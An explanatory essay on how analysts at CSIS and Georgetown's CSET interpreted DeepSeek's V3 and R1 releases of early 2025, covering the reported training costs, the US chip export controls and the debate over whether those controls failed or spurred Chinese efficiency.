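# How CSIS and CSET interpreted the DeepSeek releases of early 2025

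## The DeepSeek releases and the two research centers

DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company then little known outside the field, released a language model named R1 in January 2025. Anyone could download R1, which performed nearly as well as the best American models, and DeepSeek reported that its training cost was low. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for more than two years by then, and the release set off an argument in Washington about what those restrictions had achieved.

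Analysts drew four lessons. Some concluded that the chip controls had failed, since a Chinese company had come this close despite them. Others thought the controls could work but had loopholes at first that took a year to close. A third group took R1 as a sign that the race between the two countries had tightened and that Washington should compete harder. A fourth worried more about the model itself than about chips, because any criminal could download and alter it.

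People at two Washington research centers, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued for all of these, and colleagues at the same center often disagreed. Their views depended largely on what kind of event they took R1 to be. Writers who use a competition framing see an AI development mainly as a change in the relative position of the United States and China. Those who use a frontier-safety framing see it mainly as a change in the risk of catastrophic harm from the most capable models, whoever builds them. A writer worried about a downloadable model could be using either framing, depending on whether they fear the model or the country it came from.

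### DeepSeek, V3 and R1

DeepSeek is a subsidiary of High-Flyer Capital Management, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Liang Wenfeng cofounded High-Flyer in 2015, founded DeepSeek in 2023 and runs it as chief executive. Greg Allen, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center at CSIS, begins his CSIS paper *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* with High-Flyer because it helps to explain where DeepSeek's chips and engineers came from. By mid-2022, before the first chip export controls, High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100, then the most advanced AI chip in the world, and had spent roughly $180 million on two data centers. Only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, owned that many A100s. High-frequency traders also compete over billionths of a second, so they hire people who can make hardware run faster. Allen's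 contacts at American AI labs told him that the labs recruit from high-frequency trading too.

Developers need computing power, or compute, both to train a model and to run the finished model for users, which is called inference. A company may train a model cheaply and still lack the chips to serve it to the world. Yasir Atalan, a data fellow at CSIS's Futures Lab, made this point about China's AI industry in *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*.

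DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. The company trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and the final training run cost an estimated $5.6 million, a figure that leaves out most of what DeepSeek spent. V3 caused no panic, though CSET covered it in the January edition of its newsletter and put it at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

R1 followed on January 20, 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. It is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. OpenAI already had such a model, o1, but people who used only free chatbots had never watched a model's reasoning appear on the screen, and they enjoyed it. In *DeepSeek*, his testimony to a House subcommittee that April, Allen attributed the public excitement partly to this feature and partly to the model's Chinese origin. He thought the coverage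 was out of proportion to the technical achievement, though he also called DeepSeek a wake-up call.

DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it with almost no conditions. The release included the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it further. Models with public weights are called open-weight, but Atalan and several of his CSIS colleagues write "open source". That term is imprecise here because, as the European Union's institute for security studies (EUISS) pointed out, DeepSeek withheld its complete training data and codebase.

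Open weights make it harder to prevent misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example in a cyberattack. A company that serves a model through its own interface can monitor customers' use and cut them off. It cannot do either with copies that run on other people's machines, and users can remove the safety training from those copies. Loss of control is a different danger, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It does not require a malicious user and could arise with an open or a closed model.

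Accounts of how good R1 was varied. In the Fortune article *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip*, Goldman (2025) reported that R1 had beaten o1 on several benchmarks. Allen compared DeepSeek's January models to the best American ones of the previous summer, a lag of about half a year. Both statements can be true, because a model can win on particular tests while trailing overall, but a reader who heard only the first would think the American lead had vanished. In Goldman's article, Helen Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, called DeepSeek a "fast follower".

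### The reaction

DeepSeek's chatbot app was already available when R1 came out. By January 27 the app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app on Apple's American App Store. Nvidia's share price fell about 17 percent that day, reducing the company's value by more than $600 billion. Investors were betting that AI companies would buy fewer chips if DeepSeek could do so much with so little compute. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, and Trump called it a wake-up call.

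By February 20, Nvidia's stock had recovered most of its loss, and the major AI developers had not scaled back their plans to buy compute. ChatGPT was ahead again in the app rankings by early March. The crash is therefore poor evidence for any claim about chips, though it does show that investors had not expected a Chinese lab to come so close.

The political reaction lasted longer. Senators Josh Hawley and Elizabeth Warren wrote to Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice for commerce secretary, to urge tighter export controls. On February 17 Xi Jinping met Chinese technology executives, including Liang. Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked the app or banned it from government devices, and NASA and the US Navy told their staff not to use it.

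Some people also claimed in those weeks that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, meaning it had trained its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. If so, its success depended partly on American research that the reported training cost did not cover. Three more Chinese labs announced models before the Lunar New Year that they said matched or surpassed o1. Atalan wrote that the Chinese government had probably orchestrated the releases, but he gave no evidence, and the labs could have hurried on their own to get attention before the long national holiday.

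### The chip rules

The Commerce Department issued the first of the relevant rules on October 7, 2022. The rule set limits on a chip's total processing power and its interconnect speed, which is how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Interconnect speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must constantly share results. The limits blocked Nvidia from selling the A100 and its upcoming successor, the H100, in China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower interconnect that it could legally sell there, and Chinese companies bought them in large numbers for about a year.

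In October 2023 the department changed the limits and blocked the A800 and H800 too. Nvidia could still sell China the H20, a weaker chip. According to The Wire China, the H100, which Nvidia could never legally sell to China, had 6.7 times the H20's computing performance.

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which were legal to export for one year but illegal by the time V3 appeared. DeepSeek could have bought them lawfully before October 2023, which CSET's newsletter described as entirely plausible. Much of the argument over the controls depends on this sequence. DeepSeek seems to have succeeded under a tight embargo if one looks at the rules in force when V3 came out, but the embargo had barely begun when the company could have bought the chips.

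The Biden administration issued two more rules in its last week, both dated January 15, 2025. The Foundry Rule allowed chip factories to make advanced chips only for approved customers. It was aimed mainly at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which had made chips for the Chinese company Huawei through shell companies. The AI Diffusion Framework extended licensing to most of the world and, by Atalan's count, placed 150 countries in a middle tier that would have difficulty importing advanced chips. On February 6, Dohmen (2025) noted in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that the framework had not yet taken effect and that the Trump administration would decide whether it ever did. Neither rule took the H20 off the Chinese market, and neither could have affected R1, which DeepSeek released on January 20.

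Most of the analysts wrote before the H20's legal status changed. The chip was still legal to sell to China when Toner gave her interview in January 2025 and when Allen published his report in March. In April the White House announced that it would restrict the chip. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia expected the decision to cost it $5.5 billion. In July the administration let sales resume.

### CSIS and CSET

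CSIS is a nonprofit, bipartisan policy research organization that has worked on foreign policy and national security since 1962. Its *Financial Information* lists individuals, private foundations, corporations and government agencies as its sources of funding. *Our Donors* lists everyone who gave CSIS $5,000 or more in the fiscal year that covers the DeepSeek releases, with separate categories for companies and trade associations and for the American and allied governments. According to CSIS's *Ethics & Accountability*, every commission that the center assembles has a Republican and a Democratic co-chair.

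Researchers at three CSIS programs wrote about DeepSeek and recommended different policies. Allen's Wadhwani AI Center studies technology, economics and national security together, and he came from the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In his report, Allen defends a continuing role for chip controls. Atalan, at the Futures Lab, wanted to replace "blanket restrictions" with narrower controls and better enforcement. Matt Pearl, who directs the Strategic Technologies Program, wrote *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* with Julia Brock and Anoosh Kumar. They focused on hacking and data security, and asked Trump to ban DeepSeek under the law Congress passed to deal with TikTok.

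CSET is much younger and is part of Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, recommended $55 million over five years to launch it in January 2019, under the heading "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". A later grant of $42 million brought the total to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025, and CSET describes Open Philanthropy as its main funder. The Hewlett Foundation and the Public Interest Technology University Network have also contributed, according to CSET's account of the second grant. Toner had been at the center since its founding. She had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, when she left after voting to fire the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Later in 2025 she became CSET's interim executive director, according to ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*.

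In writing about DeepSeek, Pearl, Brock and Kumar at CSIS gave the most attention to missing safeguards, while most of the CSET pieces dealt with chips and Chinese innovation. A reader who knew only how the two centers were funded might have expected CSET to write about catastrophic risk and CSIS about rivalry with China.

CSET's writers also disagreed among themselves. Toner had "mixed feelings" about whether the controls had been wise to begin with, but opposed revoking them. Jack Corrigan, a senior research analyst, and Sam Bresnick, a research fellow, stressed in a Newsweek op-ed that Washington could not control "the inventiveness of Chinese AI developers", as quoted in CSET's summary. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang went further in the same magazine, saying that embargoes push Chinese scientists "toward creative solutions", according to CSET's summary. John Bansemer, director of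 CSET's CyberAI Project, and Kyle Miller, a research analyst, were more cautious in a report for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute. CSET's summary quotes them as writing that limits on compute "likely catalysed some of these innovations".

A view therefore can't be attributed to either center as a whole. Allen told the House subcommittee that CSIS as an institution "does not take policy positions" and that he spoke for himself. Hanna Dohmen, the CSET research analyst who testified in February, said in a footnote covering only her own testimony that her opinions represented neither CSET nor the Atlantic Council, where she is also a fellow. CSET's *Funding Policy* commits the center to independent analysis, which donors are expected to respect. The newsletter is harder to attribute because it goes out under CSET's name, but a single writer uses "I"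 at one point when discussing a different product.

### The main documents

The documents rest on quite different evidence. Allen relied heavily on unnamed officials and industry sources, who gave him material that nobody else had but that outsiders cannot easily check. Pearl, Brock and Kumar drew on tests by security companies. For CSIS's *Hawkish AI?*, Ian Reynolds, Benjamin Jensen and Atalan put more than 400 crisis scenarios to DeepSeek's V3 and compared its advice with that of other models. Their results do not describe R1, which they did not test. Dohmen spoke at a hearing on Chinese industrial policy in general, and much of her testimony concerns the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The op-eds are short arguments. Bresnick's second, written this time with Cole McFaul, appeared in Barron's as CSET's *Chinese AI Is Following a Familiar Playbook. U.S. Firms Should Worry* (2025).

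Some of the dates are approximate. Atalan describes the market fall of January 27, so he finished writing after it. Pearl, Brock and Kumar mention the first government bans and Trump's first weeks in office. Both Newsweek op-eds discuss R1 and appear in CSET's newsletter of February 20, so they were published within a month of the model's release. The date of Allen's testimony, April 8, comes from *Testimony of Dr. Julia Stoyanovich* (Stoyanovich, 2025), a statement to the same hearing.

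| Date | Center | Author and form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| After January 27, 2025 | CSIS | Atalan, commentary | R1 as a new stage of the AI race |
| Early 2025, after the first bans | CSIS | Pearl, Brock and Kumar, commentary | Misuse, data security and a proposed ban |
| March 7, 2025 | CSIS | Allen, report | DeepSeek, Huawei and the future of chip controls |
| April 8, 2025 | CSIS | Allen, House testimony | The same subjects, with more on smuggling enforcement |
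| 2025, after the January releases | CSIS | Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan, benchmark study | V3's advice in foreign-policy crises |
| January 29, 2025 | CSET | Toner, interview with Goldman | Whether to revoke the chip controls |
| January 20 to February 20, 2025 | CSET | Corrigan and Bresnick, Newsweek op-ed | The limits of a strategy built on chips |
| January 20 to February 20, 2025 | CSET | Hannas and Chang, Newsweek op-ed | Embargoes and US–China collaboration |
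| February 6, 2025 | CSET | Dohmen, commission testimony | China's science system and the effect of chip controls |
| February 20, 2025 | CSET | Newsletter | Training cost, export controls and demand for compute |
| March 6, 2025 | CSET | Bresnick and McFaul, Barron's op-ed | Cheap Chinese models as a threat to US firms |
| After R1's release in January 2025 | CSET | Bansemer and Miller, report for the London institute | R1 as an open-weight model close to the frontier |

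## What the reported training cost of $5.6 million showed

All four lessons are based on the belief that DeepSeek had built a first-rate model for very little money. That belief came from the $5.6 million training cost that DeepSeek reported for V3 in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek released no cost figure for R1 until September 2025.

### The sum

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Each trillion tokens took about 180,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), so this first stage, called pre-training, used 2.664 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek used another 119,000 to teach V3 to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. The total was 2.788 million GPU-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at $2 an hour, the rental price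 that DeepSeek assumed for an H800 chip.

The $5.6 million figure is what one successful training run would have cost if DeepSeek had rented the chips. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centers, so it did not pay this sum. DeepSeek wrote that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries and the cost of serving users, and it reflects the cost of buying the chips only through the hourly rental rate.

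In his CSIS report, Allen adds post-training to the costs excluded from the $5.6 million. That is not quite right, because the total includes about $10,000 for it. But this amount is suspiciously small, because V3 learned from the outputs of an early R1-series model during post-training, and 5,000 GPU hours can hardly have covered training that model too.

Some people suspected DeepSeek of lying about the cost. The research institute Epoch AI checked the number in *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, which gives roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could do that in 55 days at 23 percent of their top speed, and Epoch AI thought an efficient lab might have managed better. Ben Thompson also found the number plausible after a similar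 calculation in his newsletter, Stratechery. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) could not confirm which chips DeepSeek used but calculated that its methods would allow the reported efficiency on H800s. These checks show that the figure could be true, but not that DeepSeek ran V3 only on those chips.

### What R1 added

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and it published the cost of that training with the Nature paper by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The updated version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) has the same breakdown. DeepSeek first ran 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental model. It then ran the same chips for about 80 hours to train R1 and used another 5,000 GPU-hours to prepare examples for it. The total of 147,000 GPU-hours comes to $294,000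 at $2 an hour.

Headlines presented the $294,000 as the price of the whole model. One example is CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, a Reuters story that also mentioned only the 80-hour run. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted that the $294,000 was in addition to roughly $6 million for the base model. The two reported sums total about $5.87 million.

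Outsiders had expected R1 to cost more. Epoch AI estimated around $1 million in January 2025. In *DeepSeek Debates*, the consulting firm SemiAnalysis suspected that DeepSeek had not disclosed R1's compute because the figure would reveal how many chips it had (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025). The disclosed runs needed only 512 chips, which counts against that suspicion. But DeepSeek again gave costs only for the runs that worked. It acknowledged preparing for them with a smaller model on A100s but did not say how much that work cost.

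### What DeepSeek spent in all

The CSET newsletter of February 2025 put DeepSeek's total spending, including its stock of chips and earlier research, at "closer to $1 billion". That is about 180 times the $5.6 million reported for training V3. The newsletter gave no method for the estimate.

Allen relied on Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who cited anonymous industry sources. He wrote that DeepSeek and its parent High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers and had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips (10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s), plus 10,000 older A100s. Patel and colleagues were a little less definite, writing that DeepSeek had "access to" around 50,000 Hopper chips but that many of the H20s were on order. High-Flyer used some of the chips for trading. The CSET newsletter, also citing Patel, gave a figure of at least 20,000 Hopper chips, split evenly between H100s and H800s,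 so the two centers differ mainly over the H20s.

| Figure | What it covers | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| $294,000 | Turning V3 into R1, final runs only | DeepSeek |
| $5.576 million | Training V3, final run only | DeepSeek |
| Over $500 million | Chips and other hardware over the company's history | Patel and colleagues |
| About $1 billion | Chips, research and development | CSET |
| About $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate | Servers, some of them shared with High-Flyer | Patel and colleagues |

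I put little weight on the exact size of the larger figures, and the H100 count is disputed. According to CTV News, US officials said in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, while Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Still, any of the estimates rules out the popular story that a small company matched OpenAI with $6 million.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million can fairly be compared only with the cost of another training run. The CSET newsletter reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. V3 was therefore perhaps four to nine times cheaper to train than a model of similar quality, which is a large saving. Anthropic also spends billions beyond its training runs, but that spending should be left out of the comparison.

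### Where the savings came from

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. Much of the network consists of small subnetworks called experts, with 256 in each of many layers. In each of these layers, a router selects the eight experts that best suit the token, and one additional expert processes every token. A conventional model of the same size would need about 18 times as much arithmetic per token.

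Such models are hard to train because the router may overload a few experts and leave the rest idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small routing bias and adjusted it during training, making an overloaded expert slightly less likely to receive the next token and an idle one slightly more likely.

V3 also saves memory. As a model writes, it stores numbers for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them, and in a long conversation this store fills up the chip's memory. V3 keeps a compressed version and expands it when needed, which shrinks the store by up to 93.3 percent, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). One chip can then serve more users at once, so the technique matters more for inference than for the $5.6 million training cost. DeepSeek introduced it in an earlier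 model, V2, in May 2024.

DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the more usual 16-bit ones. In theory this doubles the speed, but rounding errors can build up and spoil the training. The engineers scaled numbers in small groups, so that one extreme value could not distort all the others, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit version's. Patel and colleagues noted that leading American labs had trained with 8-bit numbers for some time.

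A mixture-of-experts model sends a lot of data over the H800's slow connections because its experts sit on different machines. Epoch AI estimated that, handled naively, this traffic could take longer than the 55-day training run. DeepSeek arranged the work so that chips computed while data was in transit, and sent each token to at most four machines. Its engineers wrote some of the instructions for this in PTX, a language one level below CUDA, the software that programmers normally use for Nvidia chips. PTX also belongs to Nvidia, so using it did not make DeepSeek less dependent on the company.

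Thompson took DeepSeek's effort to improve communication between chips as evidence that it did use H800s, since a lab with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to make that effort. Allen found this persuasive but added that DeepSeek might also own other chips. Whether American export controls caused DeepSeek's efficiency is a separate dispute.

R1's reasoning came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave V3's base model problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and drew 16 attempts at each. A simple program scored the attempts for correctness and format. The training then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

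advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the problem doesn't change the model. The older standard method needs a second neural network to estimate how good an attempt is. DeepSeek used the group average instead, so it didn't need that network.

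R1-Zero's score on a demanding American high-school mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during this training. It also mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read, so for R1 DeepSeek added example answers and a further round of reinforcement learning. All this was cheap partly because V3 was already good. A weak model rarely hits on a right answer, and then there is little to reward. (OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had saved money by distilling its models as well.)

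### Was the saving on trend?

Atalan wrote in his CSIS commentary that efficiency was "the real change" between December and January. The dates don't fit this claim well, since DeepSeek had published V3's cost in December and some of the main techniques in May. Allen thought the surprise was that a Chinese lab had achieved this efficiency, not the efficiency itself. He compared AI to computer chips, whose performance for a given price has doubled about every two years for decades, so one could predict that somebody would deliver the next doubling without knowing who. The CSET newsletter, following Amodei, also described V3's low cost as part of the industry's trend.

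Allen supported this with two rates from Epoch AI. Better algorithms improved AI threefold a year, and growing compute improved it 4.6-fold. He multiplied them to get 13.8-fold a year. At that rate, he concluded, AI performance might improve more than 36,000-fold (13.8⁴) over the four years from the start of 2025 to the end of 2028, though he called the estimate "highly oversimplified".

The product describes what engineers call effective compute, not performance. The best training run of late 2028 would match a run that used 36,000 times as much compute with the methods of early 2025, but this would not make models 36,000 times better at anything. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one scale, has risen linearly since September 2024, by Epoch AI's count about 14 points a year. Even that scale doesn't measure how many times better one model is than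 another. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as degrees of temperature do.

Multiplying the rates also assumes that they are independent, and they may not be. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helped more when developers used more compute. If so, some of the gain credited to algorithms also depends on scale.

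The bigger problem for Allen's argument is that the 4.6 figure is irrelevant to DeepSeek, because it measures how fast developers increase their compute and DeepSeek's achievement was to use less. Only the algorithmic rate can show whether V3 was unusually cheap. At threefold a year, costs should fall by a factor of 1.7 over the half-year lag that Allen saw. Amodei's remark implies a factor of four to nine, so by Allen's own number V3 was ahead of the trend.

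The threefold rate is probably too low for 2024, however. It comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pre-training, according to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. Newer estimates are higher:

- Amodei suggested about tenfold a year, as Patel and colleagues reported.
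- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, put many tests on a common scale and estimated about sixfold.
- The MIRI post gives 16-fold to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls, which is the relevant question for a follower like DeepSeek.

A reader commented on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, objecting that its result depended on a few models, including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. The reader expected that excluding these models would give a rate close to earlier estimates.

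Over six months, training costs would fall by a factor of 2.4 if they were falling sixfold a year, 3.2 at tenfold and 7.7 at sixtyfold. Anthropic trained its model some time before releasing it, so the real gap was longer than six months and the expected saving larger. I think Allen was right that a cheaper model was bound to appear around then. I can't tell whether V3 was cheaper than the trend predicted, because the figures are close and there is only one rough price for comparison.

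### Would cheaper AI need fewer chips?

Atalan, Allen and the CSET newsletter all cited the Jevons paradox in response to the investors who had sold Nvidia shares. The English economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because steam power became worth using for more things. The paradox does not hold for every good. If the compute needed for each task halves, total use of compute rises only if people then run more than twice as many tasks.

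R1 was cheap to use. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. But Epoch AI attributed most of this difference to OpenAI's profit margin, and Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was selling at cost. They also pointed out that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1.

Allen's main evidence was that, after R1, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI chips and data centers in 2025, nearly 50 percent more than the record set in 2024. This refutes the prediction that demand would collapse, but it is weaker evidence for the Jevons paradox, because companies had begun planning many of these projects long before R1. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-center project, in the week of R1's release, but the CSET newsletter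 noted reports of it from March 2024. Allen also quotes a different explanation from Amodei, that AI companies want the smartest model they can afford and so put any savings into training a better one. That would keep demand high even if lower prices brought in no new users.

Rental prices are better evidence. The price of renting H100s from Amazon rose after R1 came out, as customers began running DeepSeek's models, and Patel and colleagues saw the same rise for H100s and H200s. They considered the Jevons paradox "overhyped" but closer to the truth than the idea of a chip glut. Reasoning models also add to demand for a reason unrelated to price. Every extra token takes compute to produce, and R1-Zero's answers grew during training to hundreds or thousands of tokens.

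## The argument that chip controls failed or spurred Chinese innovation

Critics soon cited DeepSeek's low training cost as an argument against the chip controls. They claimed, often in the same paragraph, that the controls had failed to hold China back and that the controls had caused the innovation that let China catch up. The two claims need different evidence, and a person can accept either without the other.

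The failure claim is short:

1. Washington restricted chips to keep Chinese labs well behind American ones.
2. R1 came within about half a year of the best American models.
3. So the controls did not work.

The claim that the controls spurred innovation has more steps:

1. The controls left DeepSeek with fewer or worse chips than it would otherwise have bought.
2. The shortage pushed its engineers to find savings that they would not otherwise have looked for.
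3. Those savings brought DeepSeek close to the best American models.
4. So the controls helped China.

The argument that the controls spurred innovation only works if they limited DeepSeek. Someone who thinks DeepSeek got all the chips it wanted can say that the controls failed, but not that they spurred anything. The argument's premises also don't fully support its conclusion, because a shortage can make engineers more inventive and still leave them worse off than they would have been with the chips.

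### Atalan's case against blanket controls

Among CSIS writers, Atalan came closest to arguing that chip controls had failed. He wrote in a commentary that DeepSeek had released R1 "contrary to what export controls promised", and that the episode showed that "export controls cannot kill innovation".

He didn't say who had made this promise or exactly what it was. R1 shows that the controls failed if their aim was to stop China from building good models at all, but if the aim was to preserve an American lead, a lag of half a year could be a partial success, depending on how long it would have been without them. R1 is also a poor test of the rules in force when it came out, because the flawed 2022 rules had let DeepSeek buy H800s lawfully.

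Atalan still expected the controls to "surely limit the scalability" of China's AI industry, since a lab that trains a model cheaply may lack the chips to serve it worldwide. DeepSeek soon had widespread outages and temporarily stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought it far more likely that it had run short of computing capacity. Larger companies reported similar trouble in November 2026, when Tencent announced a delay to its next model and Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) quoted an analyst at Counterpoint Research who attributed such delays to the chip curbs.

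Open weights weaken this prediction because a Chinese lab doesn't have to run its own model to reach users abroad. GZERO Media's *Is DeepSeek the next US national security threat?* reports that Microsoft and Amazon had added R1 to their cloud services within weeks, and neither company depends on chips in China. A chip shortage therefore limits what DeepSeek can earn from its own service more than it limits the spread of its models.

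His main example of a blanket restriction was the AI Diffusion Framework, which he thought would push the countries in its middle tier to build their own industries or turn to China. He may have been right, but R1 isn't evidence for this, because DeepSeek is in China, which the controls had targeted from the start, and the framework had not yet taken effect. He also didn't specify which chips or buyers his "more detailed and targeted" controls should cover.

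His call for a crackdown on the black market is harder to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If people who can't get chips "will innovate their own ways", as he wrote, then better enforcement should produce more of that innovation. The two positions are consistent only if enforcement is meant to limit how widely China can deploy AI, not how good its models are.

His position still appears in CSIS's work. Wessner (2026) argued in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and proposed combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation.

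### Who thought that scarcity had helped

Corrigan and Bresnick remark that Washington cannot control Chinese inventiveness, which is a weaker claim than saying that American policy caused it. CSET's summary of their op-ed lists three takeaways, none of which depends on the controls having spurred innovation: massive infrastructure spending may not be the only path to dominance, China is closer to the United States than people had thought, and China has potential advantages in global competition.

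Corrigan told GZERO Media that "necessity is the mother of invention" and that American efforts to hobble China's AI sector had "created a need" for a more efficient approach. Hannas and Chang held much the same view of embargoes.

Bansemer and Miller thought only that the constraints had probably led to some of DeepSeek's optimizations. In the passage quoted in CSET's summary, they gave memory management and synthetic data (training material that a model generates) as examples.

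The strongest version of this argument came from outside CSIS and CSET. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" China's progress. It reasoned that scarcity forced Chinese engineers to use chips efficiently, a pressure that engineers with plenty of chips feel less, and that China will have both the hardware and the efficient methods once it makes its own advanced chips. The commentary didn't estimate what Chinese labs would have done with more chips, so it could not show that they were better off without them. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* made a related argument about chip manufacturing, describing the controls as "inadvertently catalyzing" China's push for self-reliance.

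### Which techniques fit the H800

Patel and colleagues noted that the H800 had the same computing power as the H100. Nvidia reduced the speed of the links between chips in the same machine, from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers. If the controls shaped V3, the effect should show in how V3's chips exchange data.

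The clearest case is DeepSeek's decision not to use tensor parallelism in training. Developers often use this technique to divide the calculations within each layer of a model among several chips, which must then exchange results at every layer. Zhao and colleagues said they avoided it because these exchanges take too long over slow links. Without it, each chip has to hold more of the model, so DeepSeek saved memory in other ways, for example by discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. Bansemer and Miller's example of memory management is therefore connected to the controls, though indirectly. Synthetic data is a less convincing example, because generating it takes computing power. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* listed it among the reasons R1 had needed a lot of compute.

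DualPipe, the scheduling method that let V3's chips calculate while data was in transit, also fits this argument. Without it, the chips would have spent about as much time exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, about 15 percent, for managing communication. Thompson wrote in Stratechery that this "only makes sense if you are using H800s".

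He overstated the point. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that DualPipe saves time even when there is little communication to hide. Much of the traffic in V3's training also ran between machines, over a separate network called InfiniBand, at 50 gigabytes a second. The H800's slower links did not affect that network, and H100s connected in the same way would have had the same bottleneck. DeepSeek limited each token to four machines mainly to reduce this traffic.

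The biggest saving came from the mixture-of-experts design, which has even less to do with slow links. The design increases traffic between machines, so a lab worried only about slow links would have had a reason to avoid it. Google researchers were using it years before the October 2022 export controls, so it did not originate in Chinese labs working under them. Mistral, a French company that could buy H100s freely, also released a mixture-of-experts model in December 2023.

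Slow links between chips therefore explain some of how DeepSeek trained V3, but not most of why it was cheap. A general shortage of chips might explain more, since any lab with too few chips benefits from doing less arithmetic per token. Liang said in a July 2024 interview that "money has never been the problem" and that the ban on advanced chips was. But small labs everywhere are short of chips, and nobody has shown how many more chips DeepSeek would have bought without the controls.

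A chip shortage gives engineers more reason to look for efficient methods but also makes those methods harder to find, because a lab with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek's engineers found their efficient methods by trial and error, which probably required extensive compute.

### Allen's three replies

In his CSIS report, Allen responded to Angela Zhang, a law professor who had written that the United States "has inadvertently spurred" China's innovation. He conceded that this was "in one sense true". He said Chinese companies had worked on efficiency, especially the kind that suits H800s, because it was the most attractive research path open to them. But he called the argument "deeply flawed" and gave three reasons.

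Allen pointed out that all the leading labs, American and Chinese, were already trying to make AI cheaper and had a large financial incentive to. High-Flyer had been obsessed with efficient computing before DeepSeek existed and before the controls, although it cared more about fast response times. Allen found it strange to say that the controls had caused companies to do what they were already doing.

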